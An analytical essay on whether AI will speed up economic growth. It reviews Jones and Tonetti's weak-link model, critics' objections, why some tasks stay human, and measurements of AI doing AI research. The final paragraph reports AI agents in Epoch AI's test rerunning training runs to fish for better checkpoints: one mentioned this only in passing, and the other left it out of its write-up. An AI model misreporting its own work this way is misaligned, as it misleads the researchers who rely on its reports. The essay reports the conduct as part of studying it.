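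Past machines may also be a poor guide to AI. Unlike a loom, a language model can do many kinds of work, such as writing code and reading contracts, and can help redesign the work around it. If firms can reorganise production to need less of a scarce human task, their output will depend on it less than the historical σ suggests. Customers can also buy fewer products that need a lot of human work. Still, people have reorganised work around new machines for two centuries, and the historical estimates already include whatever flexibility that brought.

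### How fast tasks have passed to machines

The other crucial number is the automation rate, x, which is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. No government agency records this rate, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for an estimate.

For each sector, they first had it list tasks that were essential throughout the period and that people could do in principle. They then asked it to estimate how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. For private business as a whole, the estimates averaged 33% across tasks in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

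The share of tasks left to people therefore fell from 28% to 19% between 2000 and 2023, or about 1.7% a year. At that rate, it would halve roughly every 41 years, and people would still do 1% of tasks in the late 2190s. The share fell faster in some industries. The rate for computers and electronics was above 4% a year, and the rate for software rose substantially to a similar level.

These are counts of tasks, not shares of spending. By these estimates, people did only 19% of tasks in 2023, but labour still earned 58% of income. The formula for perfect automation uses cost shares because scarce tasks are highly paid.

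Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and in January they warned that it was the key "weak link" in their results. When they halve ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, machines' minimum advantage over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

The instructions give some reason for caution. The printed instruction for the motor industry refers to the fraction of farms that have automated each task, apparently a leftover from the agriculture version. More importantly, the lists exclude any task that didn't exist in 1950, such as fixing computers. If people still do most newly invented tasks, the 81% figure overstates how much of today's work machines do. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times, which would show whether ChatGPT's answers are consistent. Checking whether they are right would require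 factory records or other historical evidence.

### Two simulations

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better. Machines then take over more tasks, output rises, and research gets more money. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. New ideas also become harder to find as ideas accumulate, which slows the loop.

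In their first simulation, AI is one more stage in the automation of the past 75 years. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are 13% richer than if growth had stayed at 2%.

In a talk in May 2026, Jones emphasised that average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. Perhaps growth would have slowed without those inventions. If so, AI may be the next invention needed just to keep growth at 2%, a pessimistic view that Jones considers possible.

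In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their advantage over people has grown by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always need people, the growth rate then rises without limit and income becomes infinite before 2060. A real economy would run into some physical constraint first.

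The simulation starts in 2020, with growth already at twice its historical rate. Nothing like that happened, so the dates are better read as years after such a change begins. In the simulation, the explosion comes almost 40 years after machines throughout the economy start to improve like computers.

The forty-year period becomes much less gradual towards the end. In the simplified equation that Jones and Tonetti use to explain the explosion, each doubling of output takes about half as long as the one before. A four-year doubling therefore comes before a one-year doubling, so the take-off counts as slow on Christiano's test. Yet growth becomes infinite only about eight years after that four-year doubling starts. The earlier decades of modest acceleration would give people time to prepare, but only if they recognised what was coming.

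Later versions have somewhat faster growth. In his May talk, Jones gave growth rates of 7.3% for 2030 and 13% for 2040 in the fast simulation, which he called "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running trend in computer chips. In the historical simulation, incomes in 2060 were 15% above trend. McCluskey also quotes 13%, from the draft that sets σ to 0.2. A lower σ should by itself slow growth, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs.

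### The last few tasks

What happens in the very long run depends on whether machines eventually do everything. Jones and Tonetti consider three cases.

If machines take over every task by some date, output depends only on machines. Machines can build more machines and also keep improving, so growth explodes. In the historical simulation, this takes about two centuries, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February.

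If people always do a small fraction of tasks (3% in Jones and Tonetti's simulations), growth first rises and then falls back. Machine work becomes so abundant that only the human tasks limit output. Almost all income would then go to labour, and the economy could grow only as fast as people get better at those tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection.

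In the remaining case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth may settle at a steady rate or explode, depending on how strongly automation feeds back into further growth. Jones and Tonetti call the strength of this feedback Φ. Below 1, growth eventually settles down. Above 1, it explodes. They give the approximation

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g,

where h is the yearly rate at which people get better at their tasks and g is the initial growth rate of total output. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and g at 3%, Φ is about 0.98. (The exact calculation in their model gives 0.95.) The computer industry's automation rate of about 4% gives a Φ of roughly 2.

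The historical estimate is therefore very close to the boundary. In the approximation, Φ reaches 1 if x is 1.75% a year instead of 1.7%. If σ were 0.5, as in the January draft, Φ would be 1.3, well above the threshold for explosive growth. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth in the model eventually reaches 19% a year, though only after a very long time. A number that came from asking ChatGPT isn't reliable enough to choose between these futures.

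The near-term forecast is much steadier. In the historical simulation, all three cases give almost the same incomes for the next 75 years. Changing σ from 0.5 to 0.3 between drafts, along with other revisions, reduced the extra income in 2060 only from 19% to 13%. So gradualists who rely on this model have to show that machines will keep taking over tasks at roughly the historical rate, not that some work will stay human forever.

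Jones thinks AI warrants concern even if growth is slow. He argues in his essay that weak links delay the benefits but may bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. A person with an AI that far surpasses people at software engineering could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had made the economy much bigger. In his talk, Jones argued that the United States could easily justify spending $100 billion a year on safety, about a third of 1% of national output. He also expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

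### Is the past a good guide?

Critics mostly accept the algebra. Their complaint is that Jones and Tonetti have fitted it to an economy without general-purpose AI.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the model contains little specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. He was writing about the January draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration. He suggests several changes to the model that could produce faster growth.

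In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task, following a fixed pattern of which tasks are easy and which are hard. Coey instead expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are largest. This seems right, but expensive human tasks have always attracted inventors, and Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks with high labour costs tend to be automated first. The historical automation rate therefore already reflects a good deal of directed research. To change the forecast much, AI would have to make the hard tasks easier to automate, as well as more profitable.

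Coey also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas. An idea for a better AI counts the same as an idea for a better tractor, so AI research can't advance faster than research on other technologies. The computer-industry simulation in the March draft partly answers this objection, because it lets all machines improve much faster. But its rate of improvement is based on the history of one industry, and AI that improved itself might progress even faster, subject to bottlenecks inside AI research.

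Coey also doubts that the model's research parameters will stay the same once AI does some of the research. For example, AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, which would slow the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. The model represents this growing difficulty with a parameter of −2. If AI raised it to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the historical simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. This moderate change in one parameter would therefore reverse the long-run result, though Coey concedes that the evidence for such a change is still anecdotal.

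He proposes adding "digital workers", or AI labour, as a third way to do a task, alongside people and machines, with its own rate of growth. This is less of a challenge than it looks, because Jones and Tonetti already allow capital to replace a person completely at any task, and AI workers are a form of capital. Digital workers would speed up growth by raising x, and how much would depend on how quickly companies could add them and how many human tasks they could do.

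Coey's last point is that people often use AI to do a task better without handing it over. In the model, better computers never make people better at the tasks they do alone. An economist could answer by dividing each task into parts done by the machine and parts done by the person, and the person's parts would still be a bottleneck. But if AI tools helped people get 2% better at those parts each year, the assumed 0.5% a year would be too low, and growth in the case with permanent human tasks would settle at 2% instead.

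A related problem is that the list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti treat each invention as a new way to do an old task, so a tractor is a new procedure for tilling soil. They do this because, if every task is essential, adding a new one can lower output, which is an odd way to represent progress. They also tried a version in which people invent new goods that need new tasks, and report that many of the predictions were the same. But new goods could still matter if customers readily switched to products that machines can make from start to finish.

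McCluskey disagrees about timing. He expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest scenario. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned from one task to another, and that this change has hardly affected Jones and Tonetti's data. The series for computers, software, cars and retail end in 2017, the one for agriculture in 2021, and the one for private business in 2023, all before AI systems began to take over coding. An automation rate estimated from those years can show how general-purpose AI would affect growth only if such AI resembles earlier machines.

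McCluskey also argues that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human, which is only partly right. The formula works the same way whatever the scarce task is, and he himself expects limits such as energy to hold back growth after 2030. Conversable Economist makes a similar point about land and natural resources, which AI can't create. But non-human bottlenecks could ease more quickly, because people can build power stations and robots much faster than a population can grow or than people have improved at their tasks in the past.

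McCluskey's forecast depends mostly on robots. He expects them to match a typical person at general physical work by about 2030, because he thinks their software now mainly needs more data and computing power and the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones about growth to this prediction. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to stay with people for at least several decades: comforting a confused patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and negotiating a delicate business deal. McCluskey expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

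Jones's best reply is the example of self-driving cars. Robot cars completed a desert race organised by the American defence research agency DARPA in 2005, and more than 20 years later people still do most of the world's driving. This is good evidence against expecting machines to take over physical work within four years, but much weaker evidence about negotiating a deal, which doesn't require a robot.

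## Sort the remaining human tasks by what keeps them human

The formulas for weak links treat all scarce human work alike, whether a driver, a judge or a mathematician does it, and regardless of what stops a machine from doing it. But better AI removes only some of the obstacles to automation, so to estimate how long a bottleneck will last, we need to know why people still do the task.

### Five reasons a task stays with people

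Some tasks stay human because AI isn't good enough at the thinking they require. In *The Shape of AI*, the management professor Ethan Mollick gives the example of therapy, where language models offer help too readily when they should push back. This kind of work would move to machines if models improved.

Other work is hard to specify or check. An AI may be able to write any program its user can describe, but somebody still has to decide what the program should do. A lot of expertise is also hard to specify. The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that experts often know things they have never written down, and may not be able to. AI could take over this work if people recorded many examples of good judgement, if someone found a reliable automatic check, or if AI learned on the job as an apprentice does.

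Some tasks stay human because they need a body. The Gradient gives the example of research with two steps, summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. Robots would remove this bottleneck only if they were both capable and cheap. Susskind's *What Will Remain for People to Do* mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people but cost too much to replace a cleaner. Roboticists often cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as tying shoelaces. A common explanation is that evolution has had far longer to train our movements than our reasoning. Epoch AI's *Moravec's paradox* warns against treating evolution as a training run, because the genome is much too small to store the brain's connections. The evolutionary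 age of a skill may therefore be a poor guide to how long machines will take to learn it.

Some processes take a long time no matter who runs them. In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives the example of clinical trials, which often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. Putting a machine in charge wouldn't make patients recover or relapse any sooner. Trials would get faster only if the process changed, for instance if regulators accepted earlier signs that a drug works.

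Finally, people reserve some work for themselves by law or choice. London Underground drivers earn nearly twice the national median, although the technology to replace them wholly or partly has existed for decades. Chess is more popular than ever, even though computers play it far better, because spectators want to watch people. Only a change in laws, contracts or tastes would move such work to machines.

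People may also keep tasks that machines do better, because the machines are more valuable elsewhere. Susskind explains this with comparative advantage. Even if Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football. But these tasks don't support a gradualist forecast, because firms could put machines on any of them that began to hold up output.

Only two of the five reasons, AI's weakness at some kinds of thinking and the difficulty of specifying or checking work, depend on a forecast about AI's cognitive limits. Surprisingly few of the usual examples fall under either. Of the tasks that Jones and Tonetti expected to stay with people for decades, rewiring a building is physical work, and playing sports stays human because fans want human players. Caring for patients and small children requires someone physically present, and their families may insist on a person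 anyway. Only negotiating a business deal depends mainly on how well AI can reason, and even then the other side might refuse to deal with a machine.

### Work between tasks

Narayanan makes the fullest case that some cognitive work will stay with people. His keynote starts by distinguishing work that a computer can check from work that it can't. A computer can test a program, so an AI can try thousands of versions and learn from the ones that pass. He calls creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", since nobody understands it well enough to write a clear test.

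Narayanan also offers some hypotheses, which still need testing, about why AI is less creative. People seem to build complicated ideas from a few simple ones, and they can improve how they think about a problem while they work on it, which is why sleeping on one helps. He argues that today's AI can't do this.

He divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that somebody understands and is accountable for. Coding was perhaps a third of the work to begin with, so by Amdahl's law, instant coding would make the whole job at most 1.5 times as fast. But not all of the remaining work is limited by cognitive ability. An AI might check a program perfectly well and still be unable to take legal responsibility for it.

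Narayanan suggested a more radical version of the argument, that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. In a 2025 remark quoted by Willison (2025), he noted that the number of radiologists was growing even though he knew of no task at which they beat AI. He asked readers whether they could divide their own job into well-defined tasks such that automating every task would automate the job, and suspected that most would say no. The standard approach in economics, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues note, represents production as a set of independent tasks, so it leaves out whatever connects them.

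By September 2026 Narayanan had turned this into a prediction, in response to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. On his Substack account, aisnakeoil, he wrote that AI can do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will keep the "interstitial" work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential. He therefore expects no sudden change even if AI does 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. Developers might soon overcome AI's current weaknesses in creativity and judgement, so he did not base his prediction on them. It can still hold even if AI improves a great deal.

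Some evidence suggests that this work exists. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they started building tools to keep track of it.

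Real work also seems harder for AI than the neat problems in benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates of the longest task AI can complete with 80% success. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times OpenAI's measurements of its own internal work and 41 times Google's. That gap fits Narayanan's view, but it could also mean that AI is still bad at long, messy tasks and will improve.

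### The novelty bottleneck

Liang offers a mathematical version of the same idea. Suppose a job consists of E decisions. For a fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them, the AI agent can't reliably predict what its user wants. These are the novel decisions, and the user has to settle them. The user also spends time checking the agent's output, correcting its mistakes and dividing the job into pieces. Total human effort is then

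H = (ν + c₁ + c₂ + c₃) × E,

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the effort per decision that goes into checking, correcting and dividing. A job twice as large takes twice as much human effort. A better agent makes the number in brackets smaller, but effort still grows in proportion to the job.

Liang simulated this with 30% of decisions being novel and each novel decision taking one unit of effort to specify. People spent 0.84 units per decision with an ordinary agent and 0.36 with a more accurate agent that caught most of its own mistakes. Liang's settings imply that nearly all of the reduction came from corrections, which fell from about 0.49 units to 0.04. People still spent 0.30 units per decision explaining what they wanted.

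The result depends on five assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One general instruction can settle many decisions, so people have less to specify |
| Each decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | The agent guesses some novel decisions correctly, which reduces effort, but Liang expects it to stay proportional to the job |
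| Checking takes effort in proportion to output | Software tests or formal proofs can make checking almost free |
| Users already know what they want | If they find out by reacting to partial results, they have to stay involved; an agent with its own goals wouldn't need them |
| The agent doesn't learn during the job | Human effort can grow much more slowly than the job |

Liang concludes that human effort either grows in proportion to the size of the job or stays fixed, like the time it takes to state a goal. Effort stays fixed only if all four terms in the brackets are zero. If novelty disappeared but users still had to check a small fraction of the output, a job twice as large would need twice as much checking.

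This drop is sharp only in how human effort grows with the size of the job. For a job of a given size, effort falls smoothly as the share of novel decisions falls. If a job has 1,000 decisions and needs no other human work, people settle 100 of them when 10% are novel, ten when 1% are, and one when 0.1% are. But if the agent does its share instantly, the job gets ten times faster each time the novel share falls tenfold, so the speedup near the end could be abrupt, as it can be under Amdahl's law.

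Liang thinks that if the model fails, the most likely reason is that agents will learn during a job. Suppose the first decision is certain to be novel, the second has a one-in-two chance, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. A job with 1,000 decisions would then contain about 7.5 novel ones, and a job with a million would contain only about 14. As of March 2026, Liang knew of no system that could learn this way.

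Even a brief goal can leave many decisions open. Liang imagines asking an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The request takes one sentence and anyone can check the result, but the user still has to decide whether to accept an app that is legally dubious, or one that collapses after six months. People often discover such preferences only when they see a proposal. This seems the best reason to expect some human involvement to last, because it comes from people not knowing what they want rather than from any weakness in the AI. But the involvement may not take much time, since an agent that knew its user well could predict most of the answers and ask about the rest.

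Liang admits that proportional effort is mostly an assumption of the model rather than a result, and says the important question is how fast ν is shrinking and for which tasks.

### A list of whatever is left

The trouble with ν is that it depends on the agent as much as on the work. A decision is novel if today's agent can't predict the answer, so next year's agent may find it routine. Most lists of distinctively human abilities have the same weakness. People draw them up by looking at what machines can't do yet, so each list looks convincing at first and gets shorter as AI improves.

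Economists have already had to give up one list of tasks that machines supposedly couldn't do. An influential 2003 paper argued that machines could do routine tasks, which people can explain step by step, but not tasks that rely on knowledge people struggle to put into words. Susskind thinks that boundary has collapsed. He prefers to assume "task encroachment", in which machines keep taking over human tasks, gradually and in an unpredictable order.

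Explaining jokes can mostly come off the list of remaining human tasks. In 2022 Google's language model PaLM explained jokes that the researchers had written themselves, so that it couldn't have found them online (The Next Web, 2022). The language researcher Ruder was impressed, and wrote in *PaLM, DALL-E 2, Chinchilla, Chain-of-thought prompting, Values and Culture in NLP* that he had thought detecting sarcasm and irony was far out of reach. Researchers have since found ways to grade such explanations automatically. In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025), a second AI is given the key point of each joke and judges whether the explanation covers it.

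How funny a joke is seems even harder to check, but human ratings can stand in for a test. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) describes a model trained on people's ratings of *New Yorker* cartoon captions. When choosing the funnier of two captions, it did only slightly worse than Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and the best of the five experts tested.

This weakens Narayanan's claim that creativity can't be checked automatically, but doesn't refute it. Picking a good caption is easier than writing one, and experts don't always agree with the public about what is good. In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026), an expert's choices matched popular preferences 60% of the time in one comparison and 40% in another. Few fields have as many ratings as a caption contest, and it may take years to find out whether a research project was a good choice.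 Machines also haven't mastered every kind of humour. Cardiff University's *Why the long interface?* reports that language models' accuracy in telling unfamiliar puns from ordinary sentences could fall to 20%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chess is closer to the idea of work between tasks. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted "centaur" chess, in which a person and a computer play as a team. For a time, such teams seemed able to beat a computer playing alone, so people still had a role in guiding the machine. Susskind doubts that people add anything today. Judgement is much easier to train in chess than in business or science because chess has a clear winner, but the example shows that people can have a real guiding role and later lose it.

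The work people do between two tasks can also disappear when the same machine takes over both. Suppose a project has ten consecutive steps, with a handover between each step and the next. If people and AI alternate steps, a person takes part in all nine handovers. If AI does the first five steps and people do the rest, four handovers no longer involve a person. If AI does all ten steps, no handover involves a person.

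None of this proves that the list will shrink to nothing, or shows how soon it might. The human share of work could halve every few years without reaching zero, and new work also appears, such as keeping track of thousands of agents. But the gradualist's observation that everything people still do requires judgement is weak evidence that judgement will stay human, because it may just be what AI has reached most recently.

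### Can anyone test it?

Narayanan's prediction could easily become true by definition. If a task is anything people can specify well enough to hand over, whatever they still do is work between tasks, whether it takes forty hours a week or one minute. Once somebody specifies part of that work, that part becomes a task and no longer counts as work between tasks. For example, Anthropic made a test of choosing the next step in a research project, which might have seemed like work between tasks, and Claude's score rose from 51% to 64% in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

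To be useful, the prediction has to say how much of this work will remain, for how long, and whether it will limit output. Some possible findings would then count against it:

1. The human hours behind each finished project fall towards zero, and the results are as good as before.
2. Projects ten times as large need only slightly more human effort, contrary to Liang's model.
3. Agents carry out whole projects from a short statement of the goal, and judges who don't know who did the work rate it as highly as work that people directed.
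4. Companies remove people from the handovers between AI tasks, and neither speed nor quality suffers.

The opposite findings would support Narayanan. If agents became ten times faster and projects still took as long as before because everyone was waiting for a decision, the human bottleneck would be real. His team is running something close to the third test. The team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that human researchers have worked on for months but not yet published, and those researchers judge the results.

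The evidence from Anthropic is mixed. Wilmers and colleagues found that attention limits what employees get from their agents. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before and saw no bottleneck that would stop them from speeding up further. Both can be true because, under Amdahl's law, a small human share of the work allows a large speed-up before it becomes the main limit, so a company can move much faster while its employees struggle to keep up. Outsiders can't easily check METR's conclusion because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

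Any test also has to separate what AI can't do from what people won't let it do. Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it helps people stay in control, and he wants regulators to focus on AI research that runs in a closed loop without people. But if such a loop needs regulating, AI could presumably do the work people now do between tasks, at least in AI research. People would then be keeping that work by choice, and how long the bottleneck lasted would depend on politics and competition as well as technology.

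His expectation that the economy won't change suddenly has better support than his claim about cognitive work, because he also bases it on regulation, unreliable AI and the decades that organisations need to adapt. Most of those obstacles would remain for some time even if AI learned to do everything between tasks.

### A table for any forecast

The sorting matters because the same gradualist argument can be strong in one field and weak in another. A drug might take ten years to develop: two years of thinking and planning, one of laboratory work, six of trials and one waiting for approval. If AI did the thinking and planning instantly, the drug would still take eight years, which is 1.25 times as fast. An AI research project might take ten weeks, with seven weeks of thinking, coding and meetings and three weeks of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI did the first seven weeks of work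 instantly, the project would take three weeks, which is 3.3 times as fast.

The table sorts the human tasks that a forecast relies on. Many tasks have more than one obstacle, so each goes in the row for the obstacle likely to last longest. If tasks in the first two rows account for most of a forecast's time or cost, the forecast depends on AI's cognitive limits lasting, and its author should be willing to say what would prove it wrong.

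| What keeps the task human | What would move or shorten it | Tasks the forecast relies on | Share of time or cost | What would count against the forecast, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the thinking badly | Better models | | | |
| People can't easily specify or check the work | Recorded judgement, automatic checks, or AI that learns on the job | | | |
| The work is physical | Capable, cheap robots | | | |
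| The process takes time whoever runs it | A faster process | | | |
| Law or choice reserves it for people | New laws, contracts or tastes | | | |

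## Measure how much of AI research people still do

AI research is where the gradualist forecast depends most on AI's cognitive limits. Researchers do nearly all of it at a computer, no law reserves it for people, and the main delay besides thinking is waiting for training runs to finish. If AI can do this research without people, it may also improve faster at everything else, and forecasters would then have to shorten their estimates of how long other tasks will need people.

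People can have AI run an experiment they have already specified, design the experiments for a question they have chosen, or choose the question as well. AI's record differs a lot between the three. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude and has a commercial interest in looking advanced, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for the industry to slow down.

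### Carrying out experiments

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

We can learn little from these two figures about how much coding people still do. If people wrote all of the 20% of code not attributed to Claude, each engineer would be merging 1.6 times as much hand-written code as in 2024, because 20% of eight is 1.6. The true figure is probably far lower, because the 20% also includes automatically generated code and lines that Anthropic's tracking failed to attribute to Claude. One employee had written no code for about five months. But Claude also writes a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before, so its share of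 the lines doesn't measure its share of the work. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

A test with a fixed goal allows a cleaner comparison. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

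The figure of 52 depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs won't speed up by nearly that much. The human figure is also the time a person needs to reach a fourfold speed-up, rather than the most a person could achieve. Even so, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it in eleven months.

Claude has also improved on the most open-ended coding problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Its success rate on these rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. The exact numbers are uncertain because another Claude judges which sessions succeeded and the mix of problems changes over time. In one case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours; Anthropic says this would normally take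 two to three days.

Outsiders have seen much the same. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two whole research projects. The agents debugged their own hardware problems, ran hundreds of experiments and put together finished papers. The only technical fault they couldn't fix was a bug in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

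OpenAI reports similar progress. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves.) OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document describing the model doesn't mention it.

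### Designing experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents decided for themselves what to try. The problem matters because people may eventually have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score was the share of the gap closed between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two researchers working for about a week closed 23% of the gap, and the agents closed 97%.

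The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents also worked for 800 hours in total, compared with perhaps 80 for two people working for a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models. The score probably helped a great deal, because an agent that can measure every idea within hours can try lots of them without needing much judgement about which are good.

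In October 2026 Epoch AI published a test that also had a numerical score, but the agents did badly (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the chips that train AI models). Each had to invent a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen, and the agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look it up.

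On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its method made training much slower, and adjusting for this lowers the figure to 15%. Even that smaller improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so their attempts no longer tested invention. Neither model matched SDPO. Astra did best, by rebuilding part of it. Fable 5.1 started to build it too, but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks. This qualifies the evidence about execution. AI can write and run almost any experiment, but it is less good at the long, patient adjustment needed to get a new training method to work.

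The two experiments also used very different human baselines. Anthropic compared its agents with what two people managed in a week, while Epoch AI compared its agents with a finished, published success. Researchers try many methods that don't work, and most researchers probably wouldn't produce anything as good as SDPO with 3,000 hours of GPU time either. So the 15% shows that these agents can't reliably match the best human projects, but they may be closer to an ordinary researcher than that figure suggests.

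### Research taste

Anthropic says people still have better research taste than AI, meaning they are better at choosing worthwhile problems, trusting the right results and abandoning dead ends. Taste is the strongest candidate for a cognitive bottleneck in AI research, and researchers have only started to measure it.

Anthropic has tested a small part of this, which is choosing the next step in an investigation. It looked at real sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate something, such as why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, and found 129 moments when the researcher took what turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Opus 4.5, the best model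 in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the human's choice left room for improvement, which gives the models a large advantage. Either of two equally good researchers will look better if we examine only the other's mistakes. To check the judge, Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

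A rough calculation combines the two results. Suppose a fraction q of all research decisions are like the first group and the rest are like the second. The model then wins

0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

of the time, which is more than half only if q is above 68%. So unless Anthropic's researchers take a wrong turn at more than two-thirds of their decisions, their own choices were still better than Claude's more often than not. Many real decisions are neither clearly wrong nor clearly strong, and a judge who knows how the session ended still can't know where the model's suggestion would have led. But "AI beats researchers 64% of the time" would be a serious misreading of this test.

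The improvement between models is better evidence, since both were tested on the same 129 moments. With so few, chance could shift each score by about eight percentage points, so it is fairly clear that Claude improved but not how quickly.

The best outside test of research taste comes from Narayanan's team. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two strong unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models can adopt and the other about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and GPU time. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would submissions to a leading AI conference.

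They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. Before the results came in, twelve collaborators had given a median forecast of a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The agents failed even though their early hypotheses were similar to the ones the human authors had started with. They tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and dropped them. Each agent started with its most ambitious idea, so giving up quickly left it with the least interesting one. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

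Fable 5.1 made a similar mistake when it abandoned SDPO, even though its training data probably showed that the method works. In both studies, the agents were poor at telling a bad idea from a good idea that hadn't worked yet. People find this hard too, but a researcher with most of the budget left would usually try a larger experiment before giving up.

The agents also reviewed their own drafts, and never recommended acceptance across fifteen rounds of revision. They identified many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed to rethink the project. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers could use its reviews as a training signal to improve its taste. They can't yet tell whether it can, because both papers were bad, so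 a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

AI's judgement about which results to trust is mixed. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. Kirgis and colleagues found no misreporting of this kind. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, but put too much weight on the most lenient of several AI reviewers. For now, people still have to check AI research before relying on it.

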